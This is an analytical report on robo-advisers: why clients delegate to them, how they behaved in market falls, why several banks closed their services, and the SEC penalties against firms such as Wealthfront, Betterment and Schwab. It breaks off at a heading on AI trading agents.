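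Britain kept the EU's suitability rules after leaving the bloc, including the one on automated systems. In July 2023 the FCA added the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to check that customers understand what they buy. In April 2026 Britain introduced targeted support, a service between general guidance and personal advice. A firm can suggest a product or a course of action to a group of people in similar circumstances, such as those with large cash savings and no expensive debts, without assessing each person in full. The customer still has to act on the suggestion, so the service doesn't give a program standing authority. The reform is based on the idea that the cost of full suitability checks kept advice from people with modest savings, which is closer to the low-cost explanation than to the one based on legal responsibility.

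### Whether the rules brought people in

The timing of robo-advisers' growth gives this explanation little support. The American duty applied to advisers long before robo-advisers existed, and it changed little while they grew. The five largest already managed nearly $45 billion by February 2016, before either Massachusetts or the SEC's staff had published a position on them. Growth continued after the 2017 guidance, which gave clients no new protection, and Wealthfront kept adding clients after the SEC dropped its rule on conflicts. In Britain, the Consumer Duty strengthened protection, but the share of adults using automated advice was no higher in 2024, after the duty took effect, than in 2022.

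Defenders of the explanation can answer that a legal duty may be necessary for delegation without causing growth at any particular time. Few people would give standing authority to a firm that could legally do as it liked with their money. This is plausible, but it doesn't help explain why some people delegate and others in the same country, with the same protection, do not.

There is a better case that the internet adviser exemption had a causal effect, because it let start-ups accept clients nationwide without first registering state by state. If that helped robo-advisers reach the market, the law increased delegation by making the service available, whether or not clients knew the rule existed. The total managed under the exemption is tiny, which suggests that its direct effect was small, although successful firms may outgrow the exemption and drop out of that total.

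People close to the industry, none of whom measured clients' motives, attributed the growth of robo-advisers to factors other than legal protection. The Massachusetts regulators, who had reason to think about legal duties, attributed the services' popularity largely to their apparent simplicity, easy access and willingness to take small accounts. The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed to cost, convenience and worry about retirement. Klass and Perelman (2018), two lawyers at the firm, explained the growth by social and technological factors and treated the law as a framework into which the services fit.

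Clients also seem to know little about the duty. Before robo-advisers spread, a 2008 RAND study for the SEC by Hung, Clancy and colleagues found that investors typically could not tell investment advisers from brokers, who had different legal duties, yet were satisfied with the professionals they used. Many investors in more recent surveys don't know what fees they pay, so they are unlikely to know the standard of care in their contracts. In a 2015 speech, SEC commissioner Kara Stein asked whether robo-advisers' clients realised that nobody would be on the phone in a market crash, according to Financial Planning's *Regulators May Put Robo Firms Under Fiduciary Microscope*.

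Clients could still rely on the law more loosely, by assuming that a firm allowed to operate must be safe. That assumption may rest on deposit insurance, which covers savings up to a limit when a bank fails, and on a separate scheme that replaces cash and securities missing from a failed broker. Both are easier to understand than a fiduciary duty, but neither compensates clients for unsuitable advice.

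Trust in a company is also hard to separate from trust in the law, because people encounter both at once. Vanguard has the same legal duty as an online adviser with $4 million, yet clients have put vastly more money with Vanguard. If the duty were the main attraction, a famous name should matter less than it does. Reputation isn't the only possible reason, though, since large firms can offer the service to existing customers. Vanguard's clients were also less likely to leave if they had been with the company longer, although the law protected new clients equally. A well-known firm may seem trustworthy partly because regulators could punish it and it has a great deal to lose.

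None of the studies that support the other three explanations changed only the legal protection. The experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues gives weak evidence that having someone to blame matters, but the most popular choice was the algorithm, which could not be held to account. In the European bank experiment, the banker with the final say brought expertise and human contact as well as responsibility.

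Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared sales of annuities, which are retirement products that insurers sell, between US states where human brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty under common law and states where they don't. They estimated that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. This is evidence that the duty can improve what clients get, but not that it persuades more people to seek advice. The same comparison would not work for robo-advisers registered with the SEC, because their federal duty is the same in every state.

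The Massachusetts statement of April 2016, in which a regulator publicly doubted whether robo-advisers could meet their duty, might have provided a test. If clients cared about that duty, sign-ups there could have fallen relative to other states. The Wealthfront records that Reher and Sokolinski studied include clients' home states, but they end in February 2016. Even a full set of records might show no drop, since few savers read policy statements. The German bank's marketing campaigns suggest a more direct test. A firm could send the same offer to two randomly chosen groups, include a plain sentence about who is legally responsible for the program's decisions in only one version, and compare how many people join.

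## Do clients stay when markets fall?

Stock market falls offer a rough test of the four explanations, because most of them imply a particular reaction from clients who lose money. If clients need a human adviser to reassure them, those without one should leave in large numbers. If low fees and easy entry attracted them, a fall gives them no new reason to leave, since the fees haven't changed. If defaults keep them invested, most should do nothing, and their automatic deposits should continue. Legal responsibility implies little either way, because the firm's duty to clients does not cover market losses.

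In September 2015, David Lyon, who founded a software company that serves human advisers, told the trade publication ThinkAdvisor that most advisers expected robo-advisers' clients to be "running for the doors" in a downturn.

Leaving could mean closing an account, or keeping it but withdrawing money or moving it into cash. Clients can also lose a service without deciding anything, when the provider shuts it down. Each case needs its own evidence, because a client who sells every investment and holds cash has not closed an account, and a provider can shut down a service that its clients like.

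### August 2015 to the bear market of 2022

The first market fall to attract attention came in late August 2015. Aaron Klein, whose company Riskalyze sells tools for measuring risk, predicted that clients without coaching would make rash decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Robo-advisers put to the test in their first significant market correction* (2015). Betterment's director of finance said withdrawals had not risen and that 17% of clients had checked their balance over the weekend, about the usual share. A Betterment spokeswoman later said fewer than 2% had changed their mix of investments. Vanguard's hybrid service reported 9% more requests to talk to an adviser than usual.

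All these figures come from companies describing their own clients within days of the fall, and Lyon himself thought a week was too short to test people's emotions. Joe Duran, who ran a large advisory firm, also thought many people were opening a robo-adviser account while keeping money with a human adviser. The Hearts & Wallets survey later found that more than half of experienced users did this. Such clients may stay calm because they can call their human adviser.

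On February 5, 2018, the Dow Jones index fell 4.6%, and so many clients tried to log in that the Betterment and Wealthfront websites crashed. Betterment's was down for about half an hour, according to InvestmentNews' *Market pullback presents robo-advisers with biggest test yet* (2018). Clients who wanted to sell during the outage could not. Fidelity, Schwab and Vanguard also had outages. The surge shows that many clients were paying attention, but neither Betterment nor Wealthfront said how many logged in or how much they withdrew.

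Markets fell much further in early 2020. The average robo-adviser portfolio lost about 15% in the first quarter, according to Backend Benchmarking, a research firm that opens accounts with robo-advisers to track them. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost almost 20%. In InvestmentNews' *How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off* (2020), a Betterment spokeswoman said that more money had come in than gone out, although some clients had moved towards cash. Company spokespeople also said that Betterment's new sign-ups in the first quarter were 25% higher than a year earlier and that Wealthfront's had jumped 50% on a single day in February.

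A sharp fall in share prices should trigger rebalancing, but Backend Benchmarking saw very few such trades after the last week of February. Its head of research, David Goldstone, guessed that managers were waiting for prices to settle. If he was right, managers were overriding the programs while clients were not.

Bianchi and Brière's French study is the best research on how clients behave in falling markets. Savers acted on the program's alerts about half as often when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020 as at other times. Many stopped following the advice when it would have meant buying shares.

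The 2022 bear market (a fall of at least 20%) lasted longer than the one in 2020, so it should be a better test, but the published evidence is weaker. Wealthfront's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2025), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, reports that its investment assets declined that year but doesn't separate falling prices from withdrawals. It also states that "we do not typically see net withdrawals from investing accounts" when performance is poor. A company is legally liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so this is stronger evidence than a spokesperson's remark, but "typically" allows for exceptions. The prospectus also says that market falls do not cause clients to leave. Seven months later, Wealthfront's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, made the more modest claim that clients' commitment to passive investing "reduces withdrawals".

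After the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to zero in March 2020, balances in Wealthfront's cash accounts fell 71%, from $8.3 billion to $2.4 billion. The company's prospectus calls the decline brief, although the dates it gives are 26 months apart. Some of the money went into Wealthfront's own investment accounts. Since these clients moved their money when it stopped earning interest, inertia alone is a poor explanation of why investors stayed when markets fell.

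### Monthly figures for 2025 and 2026

Wealthfront now publishes monthly net deposits, the money clients put in minus what they take out, excluding market gains and losses. The unaudited figures cover two recent falls. In spring 2025 the S&P 500 dropped by about 10% after the United States announced new tariffs, and in March 2026 Wealthfront's investment assets shrank by 4.5%. The table comes from Wealthfront's *Monthly Metrics Report for March 31, 2026* (2026).

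| Month | Net deposits, investment accounts | Net deposits, cash accounts | Clients at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | +$173 million | +$1,030 million | 1,246,000 |
| April 2025 | +$35 million | −$538 million | 1,264,000 |
| May 2025 | +$250 million | +$1,162 million | 1,279,000 |
| January 2026 | +$592 million | −$839 million | 1,417,000 |
| February 2026 | +$416 million | −$145 million | 1,429,000 |
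| March 2026 | +$352 million | +$244 million | 1,443,000 |

When markets fell over tariffs in April 2025, net deposits into investment accounts dropped by four-fifths, but they stayed positive and recovered in May. The larger outflow came from cash accounts, possibly because Americans pay their income tax in April. The market fall in March 2026 had less effect on deposits. Excluding new deposits, investment accounts lost about $2.6 billion, or 5%, but clients added $352 million, slightly more than the monthly average of $326 million over the previous twelve months. Lambe reported that clients added $338 million in September 2026.

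Money also left the cash accounts when markets were rising. Wealthfront's *Monthly Metrics Report for December 31, 2025* shows net withdrawals of $208 million across the platform in December, a calm month in which investment assets grew. The company's total deposits can therefore suggest that clients are panicking when they are not.

Net figures can hide large withdrawals. April's $35 million could mean that clients put in $40 million and took out $5 million, or put in $500 million and took out $465 million. Automatic deposits also make a panic harder to see. In July 2025 more than 17% of Wealthfront's clients had recurring or direct deposits, and clients with recurring deposits put in over $2,600 a month on average. If the two groups are roughly the same, about 224,000 people were adding some $580 million a month without making a new decision each time. Much of that is probably wages going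 into cash accounts, but some of the money that kept arriving in April 2025 came from instructions that clients had given earlier and did not cancel, as the default explanation predicts.

These figures do rule out a mass exit of clients. The number of clients grew in every month of both falls, and investment accounts took in more than they paid out. But both falls were short. At the end of April 2025 the investment accounts were worth almost exactly what they had been worth a month earlier, so a client who didn't check their account during the month would not have noticed the fall.

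### Wealthfront's 95% retention

Wealthfront's prospectus reports that the company kept about 95% of its clients in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which ran from February 2023 to January 2025. Its annual report gives a figure of over 95% for fiscal 2025 and 2026. These are the most useful published numbers on client retention at a large robo-adviser without human advisers, but they depend on how Wealthfront defines a client who has left.

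To calculate its retention rate, Wealthfront divides the number of clients who left during the year by the number it had at the start, and subtracts the result from one. It counts clients as having left only after all their accounts have had a zero balance for 45 days in a row. Someone who sells a $50,000 portfolio and moves the money into Wealthfront's cash account therefore counts as retained, and so does someone who withdraws all but $10. Keeping any money with the company is a much weaker test than still letting its program invest for you. The rate also includes people who have only had a cash account. At the end of January 2026, 27% of clients had opened one type of account and then added the other, so most had probably used only one.

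If a company keeps 95% of its clients each year, about 77 of every 100 remain after five years. This assumes that new and established clients leave at the same rate. New clients often leave faster, and in that case fewer than 77 of 100 new clients would remain.

Wealthfront has no human advisers, yet its 81% retention after four years falls between the 76% in the lowest tier of Vanguard's hybrid service and the 83% in its middle tier. If clients generally needed continuing contact with a person to stay, Wealthfront should have done much worse than the Vanguard tiers with dedicated advisers.

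The ranking might change if both firms defined leaving the same way. Vanguard counted clients as leaving when they left the advisory service, even if they kept a self-managed account. Many of those clients would have counted as staying under Wealthfront's definition. If another 2% of Wealthfront's clients sold all their investments each year but left cash in their accounts, the investment service would retain 93% of its clients a year and 75% after four years, about the same as Vanguard's lowest tier.

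Wealthfront's clients are also younger, averaging 38 years old compared with 64 in the Vanguard studies, so they have more time to recover from a loss. Most of Vanguard's data come from before 2020, while Wealthfront's figures begin after the 2022 bear market and include only one short fall, in April 2025. It's impossible to tell from Wealthfront's figures how many clients without an adviser would leave during a long decline.

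Wealthfront also reports that clients with more than $100,000 are more likely to stay than those with less. At Vanguard, too, the wealthiest clients left least often, but they also got the most attention from advisers. Wealthfront's wealthier clients get no adviser, so wealthier clients can be more likely to stay even without one. This adds to the doubts about Rossi and Utkus's model, in which the level of service, rather than wealth, explains the difference.

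The company also advertises a measure that covers earlier market falls. For eleven years in a row, its revenue from existing clients was more than 120% of what the same clients had brought in the year before, even after counting those who left. This does not show that few clients left, because the measure would still be 120% if ten of every 100 closed their accounts and the other 90 each brought in a third more revenue. Rising share prices and larger cash balances can produce such an increase without any client deciding to trust the program more.

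The comparison is strong evidence against the advisers' 2015 prediction that clients with nobody to call would flee, but weak evidence against Greig and colleagues' finding that good advisers keep about four more clients in every 100 over three years. Differences between the two companies could easily hide an effect that small. Retention figures also leave out people who never joined because there was no adviser.

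### Services that closed

Several large firms have given up on robo-advisers since 2022. JPMorgan announced in December 2023 that it would close its American service. A spokesperson said that robo-investing had not taken off as expected and "hasn't scaled or become profitable for many, including us" (ThinkAdvisor, *JPMorgan to Unplug Its Robo-Advisor, Citing Weak Demand*, 2023). The same article lists earlier departures, including the retirement-plan service Blooom, which closed in late 2022, and FutureAdvisor, which BlackRock sold to Ritholtz Wealth Management in 2023.

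Goldman Sachs followed in April 2024 by selling its Marcus Invest accounts to Betterment, which at the time managed more than $45 billion for over 850,000 customers, according to Betterment's *New Customers and Assets to Expand Scale of Award-winning Retail Platform* (2024). A Goldman executive said the bank wanted to concentrate on its savings business, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Goldman Sachs to Shutter Marcus Invest and Sell Robo-Advisor Accounts*. Goldman's president, John Waldron, said of the bank's attempt to compete, "I think we learned it's a lot harder than we thought it was."

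Ellevest, an investment firm for women, transferred its automated accounts to Betterment in February 2025 to focus on wealthy clients (InvestmentNews, *Ellevest exits robo-advice business, transfers assets to Betterment*, 2025). The Swiss bank UBS has closed two robo-advisers. It shut the British one, SmartWealth, less than two years after launching it because it saw limited "near-term potential" (City A.M., *UBS closes robo-advisor Smartwealth after less than two years*). It also closed the American one (Welsch, *UBS to Close Robo-Advisor, Joining Big Banks' Retreat From Digital Advice*, 2025).

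None of these firms said that clients had panicked or left in large numbers. Clients lost the service, and what happened to their money depended on the arrangement the provider chose.

| Service | Year it ended | What happened to clients' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| UBS SmartWealth, Britain | 2018 | UBS sold the investments and returned the cash |
| J.P. Morgan Automated Investing | 2024 | Clients kept the investments and had to manage them |
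| Marcus Invest | 2024 | Betterment took over the accounts |
| Ellevest's automated service | 2025 | Betterment took over the accounts |
| UBS Advice, United States | 2025 | UBS moved them to a managed service with human advisers |

The change was greatest for JPMorgan's clients. The bank told them that they would be "solely responsible" for decisions in their accounts and that anyone comfortable with this did not need to do anything. It did not sell their investments, so a client who ignored the notice kept the same funds but no longer had a program to rebalance them, even though doing nothing had previously left the software running the account.

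### Weak demand or expensive customers

The services may have closed because too few people wanted a robo-adviser, or because the firms spent too much finding those who did. Goldstone, by then at Condor Capital Wealth Management, favoured the second explanation. He told ThinkAdvisor that many firms had wrongly expected cheap, easy services to "essentially sell themselves", and that low fees on small accounts leave little to spend on attracting clients.

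A robo-adviser can take many years to earn back what it spends to win a client. A client with $10,000 who pays a 0.25% annual fee brings in $25 a year. If the firm spends $300 on advertising for each client it wins, it needs twelve years of fees to recover that money, before covering any other costs. If 5% of clients leave each year, it needs about eighteen years.

The robo-advisers that survived have ways around the problem. Wealthfront says that existing clients referred more than half of its new ones over the past two fiscal years. In fiscal 2026 it earned 74% of its revenue from cash accounts and about 25% from investment advice. Vanguard and Schwab could offer the service to their existing customers. Betterment's purchases also fit Goldstone's explanation, because the accounts that Goldman and Ellevest no longer wanted were worth having for a company already set up to serve them.

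Yet the cost of finding customers can't be the whole explanation for the banks, because they already had plenty of customers to approach. Goldman held more than $110 billion in Marcus savings accounts, according to moomoo's *Goldman sells Marcus Invest accounts to Betterment*. Marcus Invest opened in February 2021 with a $1,000 minimum and drew just over 10,000 accounts in its first few months, most of them from existing clients. Reaching savers who already used the bank should have been cheap, so the small response points to weak demand. Most of the clients the German bank contacted also did not join. But Goldman's interest in the service faded as the bank retreated from consumer finance, so savers may have heard little about it.

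Consultants at Datos Insights blamed both causes in *Wrong Product, Wrong Client*, and argued that the main problem was weak demand from millennials and Generation Z. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 Cogent survey, in which more than half of Generation Z investors with at least $100,000 used robo-advice, or with Wealthfront, where 77% of clients were born after 1980. The consultants also wrote that JPMorgan's service had reached $55 billion without much marketing, which would have made it larger than Betterment. That figure may include self-managed accounts, which the bank had sold under the same brand.

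Josh Brown, the chief executive of Ritholtz, which sells personal advice, argued that JPMorgan's service failed because people want such advice, which takes talent and attention. When Schwab announced in December 2025 that it would end a service combining its program with human planners, he declared that human advisers had won, according to InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025). But Schwab kept its automated service, which charges no advice fee. The hybrid cost $300 at the start and $30 a month, or $660 in the first year. Clients who valued a human adviser may not have thought one was worth that much, or may have preferred a traditional adviser.

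JPMorgan has kept its British robo-adviser, Nutmeg. It has renamed the service J.P. Morgan Personal Investing and is adding a platform for people who want to choose their own investments, according to WealthBriefing's *Goodbye Nutmeg, Hello JP Morgan Personal Investing*. Clients can still have the bank manage a portfolio for them.

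## What complaints, inspections and penalties show

Clients may stay with a robo-adviser because it serves them well, or because they can't tell when it doesn't. Between December 2018 and March 2026 the SEC penalised at least eight robo-advisers, including Wealthfront, Betterment and Schwab, and some of the faults had lasted more than three years. Complaints could show whether clients noticed.

### Where a complaint ends up

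No public source counts complaints about robo-advisers as a group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a public complaint database that names companies, but it covers loans, credit cards, bank accounts and money transfers, not investment advice, which Congress left to the SEC. A complaint there about a company such as Wealthfront would therefore probably concern its cash account or a delayed transfer, not the program's choice of investments.

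The SEC accepts complaints about advisers but doesn't publish them firm by firm. The form advisers use to register lists penalties but not ordinary complaints. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, publishes its arbitrators' decisions and sorts its statistics by type of product and allegation. FINRA doesn't record whether a person or a program chose the investments. Many advisers' contracts also send disputes to private arbitrators, whose cases never enter FINRA's records.

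Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, comes closest to a usable count. It names the firm in each published decision and reports complaint numbers by firm twice a year. But it categorises complaints by product, such as an investment account or a pension, so automated advice is again not counted separately. The half-yearly tables include only firms with at least 30 new complaints in that period. A service with 100,000 clients could generate 58 complaints a year, or about one for every 1,700 clients, and never appear in the tables.

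Even a firm's own count of complaints would be hard to turn into a useful rate. Wealthfront's rate would depend on whether the count was divided by clients or by accounts, and neither would be a good measure of the investing program, because many clients hold only cash. A fair comparison with human advisers would also have to adjust for account size, since people are more likely to pursue a loss of $20,000 than one of $100.

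A low number of complaints could hide a good deal of harm, because a client has to notice a problem, blame the firm, find the right agency and decide that complaining is worth the effort. The faults at Betterment cost more than 25,000 accounts an average of about $160 each. If one in 100 of those clients had complained, several agencies would have received about 250 complaints between them over four years. Even that may be too high, since few clients are likely to notice a benefit they never received.

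The clearest public sign of discontent with a named robo-adviser is a class action against Schwab. Clients alleged that the cash in their portfolios had cost them up to $500 million in missed gains, and a court dismissed the case in June 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). That same month, Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle the SEC's case about the same cash, so a failed client lawsuit is poor evidence that the firm did nothing wrong.

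### What inspectors found in 2021

SEC inspectors can examine firms without waiting for a complaint. They examined a varied group of firms that offered automated advice and published the results in November 2021 as *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice*. Nearly all the firms received a deficiency letter, which lists faults to correct, according to a summary by the law firm Dechert, *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Inspectors often send such letters to traditional advisers too, so the kinds of fault matter more than the number of letters.

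Most of the firms had inadequate compliance programs. Some had no written procedures for checking that their algorithms worked as intended or that rebalancing happened as they had told clients it would. Many did not test whether their advice matched clients' goals. Some questionnaires asked for only a few pieces of information, and some firms never followed up to ask whether clients' circumstances had changed. The inspectors warned that weak supervision made coding, rebalancing and trading errors more likely.

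More than half of the firms had misleading or deficient advertising. Some suggested that the insurance scheme for failed brokers would protect clients from falling markets, which it does not. Others left it unclear whether a human adviser was available. More than half also had contracts that limited their liability in ways that might conflict with their fiduciary duty. Melanie Fein made the same complaint about the agreements she read in 2015.

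The inspectors also checked whether the programs treated clients as individuals. A firm that runs the same portfolio for thousands of people resembles an investment fund and may have to register as one. It can avoid this by meeting conditions that include letting clients set reasonable restrictions, contacting them every quarter, and giving them access to staff who know the account. Some firms fell short of these conditions by banning restrictions or making them difficult to set, for example by moving the client to a different portfolio. Others offered only technical support or reserved knowledgeable staff for larger accounts.

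According to the Federal Register, nearly half of the firms that claimed the internet adviser exemption did not qualify for it, and many of those had no other basis for registering with the SEC. One firm, Ajenifuja Investments, stayed registered for more than three years without an interactive website, until the SEC cancelled its registration in 2019. In August 2026 the SEC also brought 38 actions against entities it accused of filing false registration forms to look like legitimate American advisers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). Registration may therefore not mean that anyone has checked the firm.

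These proportions describe the firms the inspectors selected, not all robo-advisers, and the inspectors mostly used words such as "most" and "many" instead of numbers. The findings also concern procedures more than losses, and an algorithm that a firm never tests may still work.

Firms with sound compliance programs received no criticism of their portfolio management, and rarely any of their marketing or billing. Firms that tested their algorithms at least quarterly often involved portfolio managers, compliance staff or auditors as well as the programmers. Most firms restricted who could change the code and told compliance staff about important changes in advance.

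### Eight penalties

The table covers seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, Emperor Investments paid $25,000 in 2021 over misleading claims about its performance and undisclosed payments to bloggers (InvestmentNews, *SEC fines robo-adviser Emperor Investments for false disclosures*, 2021). Most of the firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

| Firm and year of penalty | Fault | How long it lasted | Accounts affected | Penalty |
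|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | Said it monitored accounts for trades that cancel a tax loss, but did not | October 2012 to May 2016 | At least 31% of those using tax-loss harvesting | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | Advertised returns from a flattering selection of accounts | 2016 to April 2017 | SEC gave no number | $80,000 |
| SoFi Wealth, 2021 | Moved clients into its parent's funds without disclosing the conflict | One day in April 2019 | About 20,000 | $300,000 |
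| Wahed Invest, 2022 | Promised rebalancing that it did not do and advertised funds that did not exist | September 2018 to July 2019 | SEC gave no number | $300,000 |
| Schwab, 2022 | Misled clients about how it set their cash holdings | March 2015 to November 2018 | SEC gave no number | $135 million, plus $52 million in profits and interest |
| Betterment, 2023 | Misdescribed its tax-loss harvesting | 2016 to 2019 | More than 25,000 | $9 million |
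| Ally Invest, 2026 | Did not disclose why it held 30% of clients' money in cash | September 2019 to August 2025 | SEC gave no number | $500,000 |

### Tax savings that did not arrive

The SEC (2018) brought its first two cases against robo-advisers on the same day. Wealthfront had told clients that it monitored their accounts to avoid wash sales, in which a repurchase within 30 days cancels a tax loss, but it had not programmed its software to do this. The software sometimes caused wash sales when it rebalanced accounts, and it allowed others when clients ordered trades.

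The amounts were small. Wash sales came to about 2.3% of the losses the program harvested between 2014 and 2016, according to the SEC's 2018 settlement order, *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC*. For a client with $3,000 of harvested losses, that is $69. At a 24% tax rate, the client would have saved about $17 less that year, and might recover some of it later.

The claim about monitoring was on Wealthfront's website throughout the months Reher and Sokolinski studied, when the number of clients in their sample more than doubled. From mid-2014 to mid-2015 the company also paid bloggers about $97,000 for referring new clients, without the disclosures the rules required. The referrals brought in tens of millions of dollars. Some people who seemed to be responding to an easy, cheap service may have been following a recommendation they did not know was paid for.

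Wealthfront's penalty went to the US Treasury, not to its clients. It equalled about three days of fees, assuming clients paid 0.25% a year on all of the $11 billion the company managed. Hedgeable paid less, but it managed only $81 million, so its penalty was more than 40 times as large relative to its assets. Hedgeable had compared its returns with those of two competitors, but it used fewer than 4% of its own accounts, which had done better than average, and the competitors' returns did not come from their actual trading models.

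Wealthfront also had to send every client a copy of the order within 30 days, a rare case of a robo-adviser having to tell all its clients about a fault. The monthly client figures Wealthfront now publishes cover much later years, so they don't show whether anyone left because of it.

Betterment's faults were harder to detect. The SEC (2023) found that the company had changed how often its software looked for losses without telling clients, had not disclosed a programming constraint that affected some of them, and had made two coding errors that stopped the program harvesting losses for others. Suppose a client buys a fund for $2,000, and it drops to $1,800 on Tuesday and recovers on Wednesday. A program that checks every day records a $200 loss, while one that checks every other day may miss it. When the program misses a loss, the client sees no trade, just as on a day with nothing to harvest.

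The SEC said clients lost about $4 million in tax benefits and ordered Betterment to distribute its $9 million penalty to those affected. It also found that Betterment had changed its advisory contract without notifying clients in advance. Clients who had agreed to standing authority could not count on being told when the software or the terms changed.

### Cash that paid for a free service

Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. It told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of their money stayed in cash. But according to NAPA's report on the SEC's order, management had decided that the portfolios should hold an average of at least 12.5% in cash, and then set the amount in each model portfolio to reach that goal. The portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash.

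Schwab put this cash in its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid to clients. The cost to the client can differ from the income to the firm. For example, using invented rates, suppose a client has $10,000, including $1,250 in cash, and the bank pays the client 1% on that cash and lends it out at 3%.

| Over one year | Other investments gain 5% | Other investments lose 10% |
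|---|---|---|
| Client's interest on the cash | +$12.50 | +$12.50 |
| Result if the client had invested the $1,250 instead | +$62.50 | −$125.00 |
| Effect of holding cash on the client | −$50.00 | +$137.50 |
| Bank's income from the cash | +$25.00 | +$25.00 |

In the good year the bank earns $25, the same as from a 0.25% advisory fee, but the client gives up $50. No charge appears on the client's statement. In the bad year the bank still earns $25, but the cash protects the client, who could reasonably think afterward that it had worked as intended.

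The example leaves out that cash also makes a portfolio less risky, so holding some can be sensible. Schwab defended itself by calling cash a key part of investing, according to NAPA. But the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) says the company's own data showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors*, a law firm's analysis, adds that under certain conditions the cash could cost clients about as much as a typical advisory fee, so anyone who chose Schwab because it was free did so without knowing the full price.

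The clients received their settlement cheques in January 2023, more than four years after the misleading statements stopped, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schwab Sends Settlement Checks to Robo-Advisor Clients* (2023). Schwab did not have to abandon the cash holding, but it now tells clients that their portfolios usually hold more cash than similar ones because clients pay no fee, and that this creates a conflict of interest. In June 2026 Schwab was paying 3.21% on the cash, a rate it ties to the yield on one of its money market funds. Clients lose much less at that rate than at 1%, but the bank still gains from having more cash to lend.

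Ally Invest, a sister company of the online bank Ally, did something similar on a smaller scale. From September 2019 it offered an account with no advisory fee that kept 30% of the client's money in cash. Clients knew about the cash, which Ally described as a buffer against risk, but Ally did not tell them it had chosen 30% partly to make up for the missing fee, according to American Banker's *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions*. It also told them that Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard theory of diversification, guided its portfolios, but it did not use the theory to set the cash share.

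Ally recommended that account by default to new clients until September 2022, so anyone who accepted the recommendation without comparing alternatives got the version in which the company's interest was strongest. Ally ended that default three months after Schwab's settlement but did not correct the disclosure until August 2025, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. By then Ally had 79,943 advisory clients and managed $1.389 billion for them, according to the SEC. It is not clear how many of them had that account.

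Ally's penalty of $500,000 was a tiny fraction of Schwab's, and the SEC did not find that clients had lost money. Manatt reads the case as a sign that the agency will punish a misleading disclosure even without proof of harm. The two cases, four years apart, also suggest that a large penalty for one firm does not quickly end the same practice at another.

### Changes made without asking

The SoFi case shows that a firm with standing authority to trade for clients can use it to benefit its own business. On April 12, 2019, SoFi sold funds held in about 20,000 client accounts and bought two new ones run by its parent. The SEC (2021) found that SoFi wanted the new funds to receive a large sum on their second day of trading to make them more attractive to the market. It had not explained this to clients or considered their taxes, and many clients had to report taxable gains. The penalty was about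 $15 an account.

Wahed Invest, which offers portfolios that comply with Islamic law, also put clients' money into a fund of its own without first disclosing the conflict of interest. The SEC (2022) found that for most of the year before that, Wahed had not rebalanced accounts, although it had promised to do so periodically. Wahed also had no written procedures for ensuring that the investments continued to comply with Islamic law, the feature that set it apart from its competitors.

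A firm's staff can also depart from the system it advertises. In September 2026 Zoe Financial, a service that matches people with human advisers, agreed to pay $450,000 over an undisclosed conflict of interest. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC fines Zoe Financial $450K over undisclosed referral conflict* that Zoe's salespeople had often gone beyond the matching algorithm when they recommended advisers. Zoe is not a robo-adviser, but its clients, like those of robo-advisers, could see the recommendation and not how the firm arrived at it.

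### Who could have noticed

Clients could see the new funds in their SoFi accounts and the cash in their Schwab and Ally accounts, but not the firms' reasons for putting them there. Schwab's clients sued over the cash, which suggests that people complain more readily about things that appear on their statements. But the evidence that Schwab expected the cash to reduce returns was in internal analyses that only the company and the SEC could read.

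Clients could find other faults only by checking. A Wahed client could have compared the account with its target mix and found that it had drifted. A careful Wealthfront client might have found some wash sales, because American brokers report them on annual tax forms when the repurchase happens in the same account. The client would then have had to compare them with the firm's statement about monitoring. Vanguard's clients spent less and less time on its website after they joined, so probably few people make such checks.

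Almost no client could have discovered Betterment's missed tax-loss harvests or Hedgeable's selection of accounts. A client would have had to work out which trades Betterment's program should have made, or see the other 96% of Hedgeable's accounts.

Inspectors had that access, and they took part in most of the cases. SEC examinations led to the Wahed and Betterment investigations and contributed to the Schwab investigation, and examination staff assisted in the Wealthfront and Hedgeable cases. The SEC did not mention client complaints when it announced these cases, but this is weak evidence that nobody complained, because the agency seldom reveals what part complaints played.

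However, the SEC penalised Wealthfront more than six years after the false statement first appeared, and Schwab more than seven years after its first misleading disclosure. Every firm in the table had corrected or ended its fault before the penalty, so the SEC's announcements came too late for almost all clients to act on them.

The number of penalties also depends on how closely the SEC examines firms. It brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's leaders say they don't measure success by case counts or dollar amounts. A year with few penalties for robo-advisers could mean that the programs have improved, or that the SEC has examined fewer of them.

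## AI agents that trade and spend for their users

The robo-advisers in the SEC's cases chose from short lists of funds, under rules that their own staff had written. The AI agents that brokers began connecting to customer accounts in 2026 can pick almost any share the broker offers, and they usually run on a model from a company other than the broker. Agents are as easy to sign up for as robo-advisers, but they come with no human adviser, and the customer is responsible for their trades. The newest ones need the customer's approval before each trade unless the customer turns that setting off.

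### What the brokers offer

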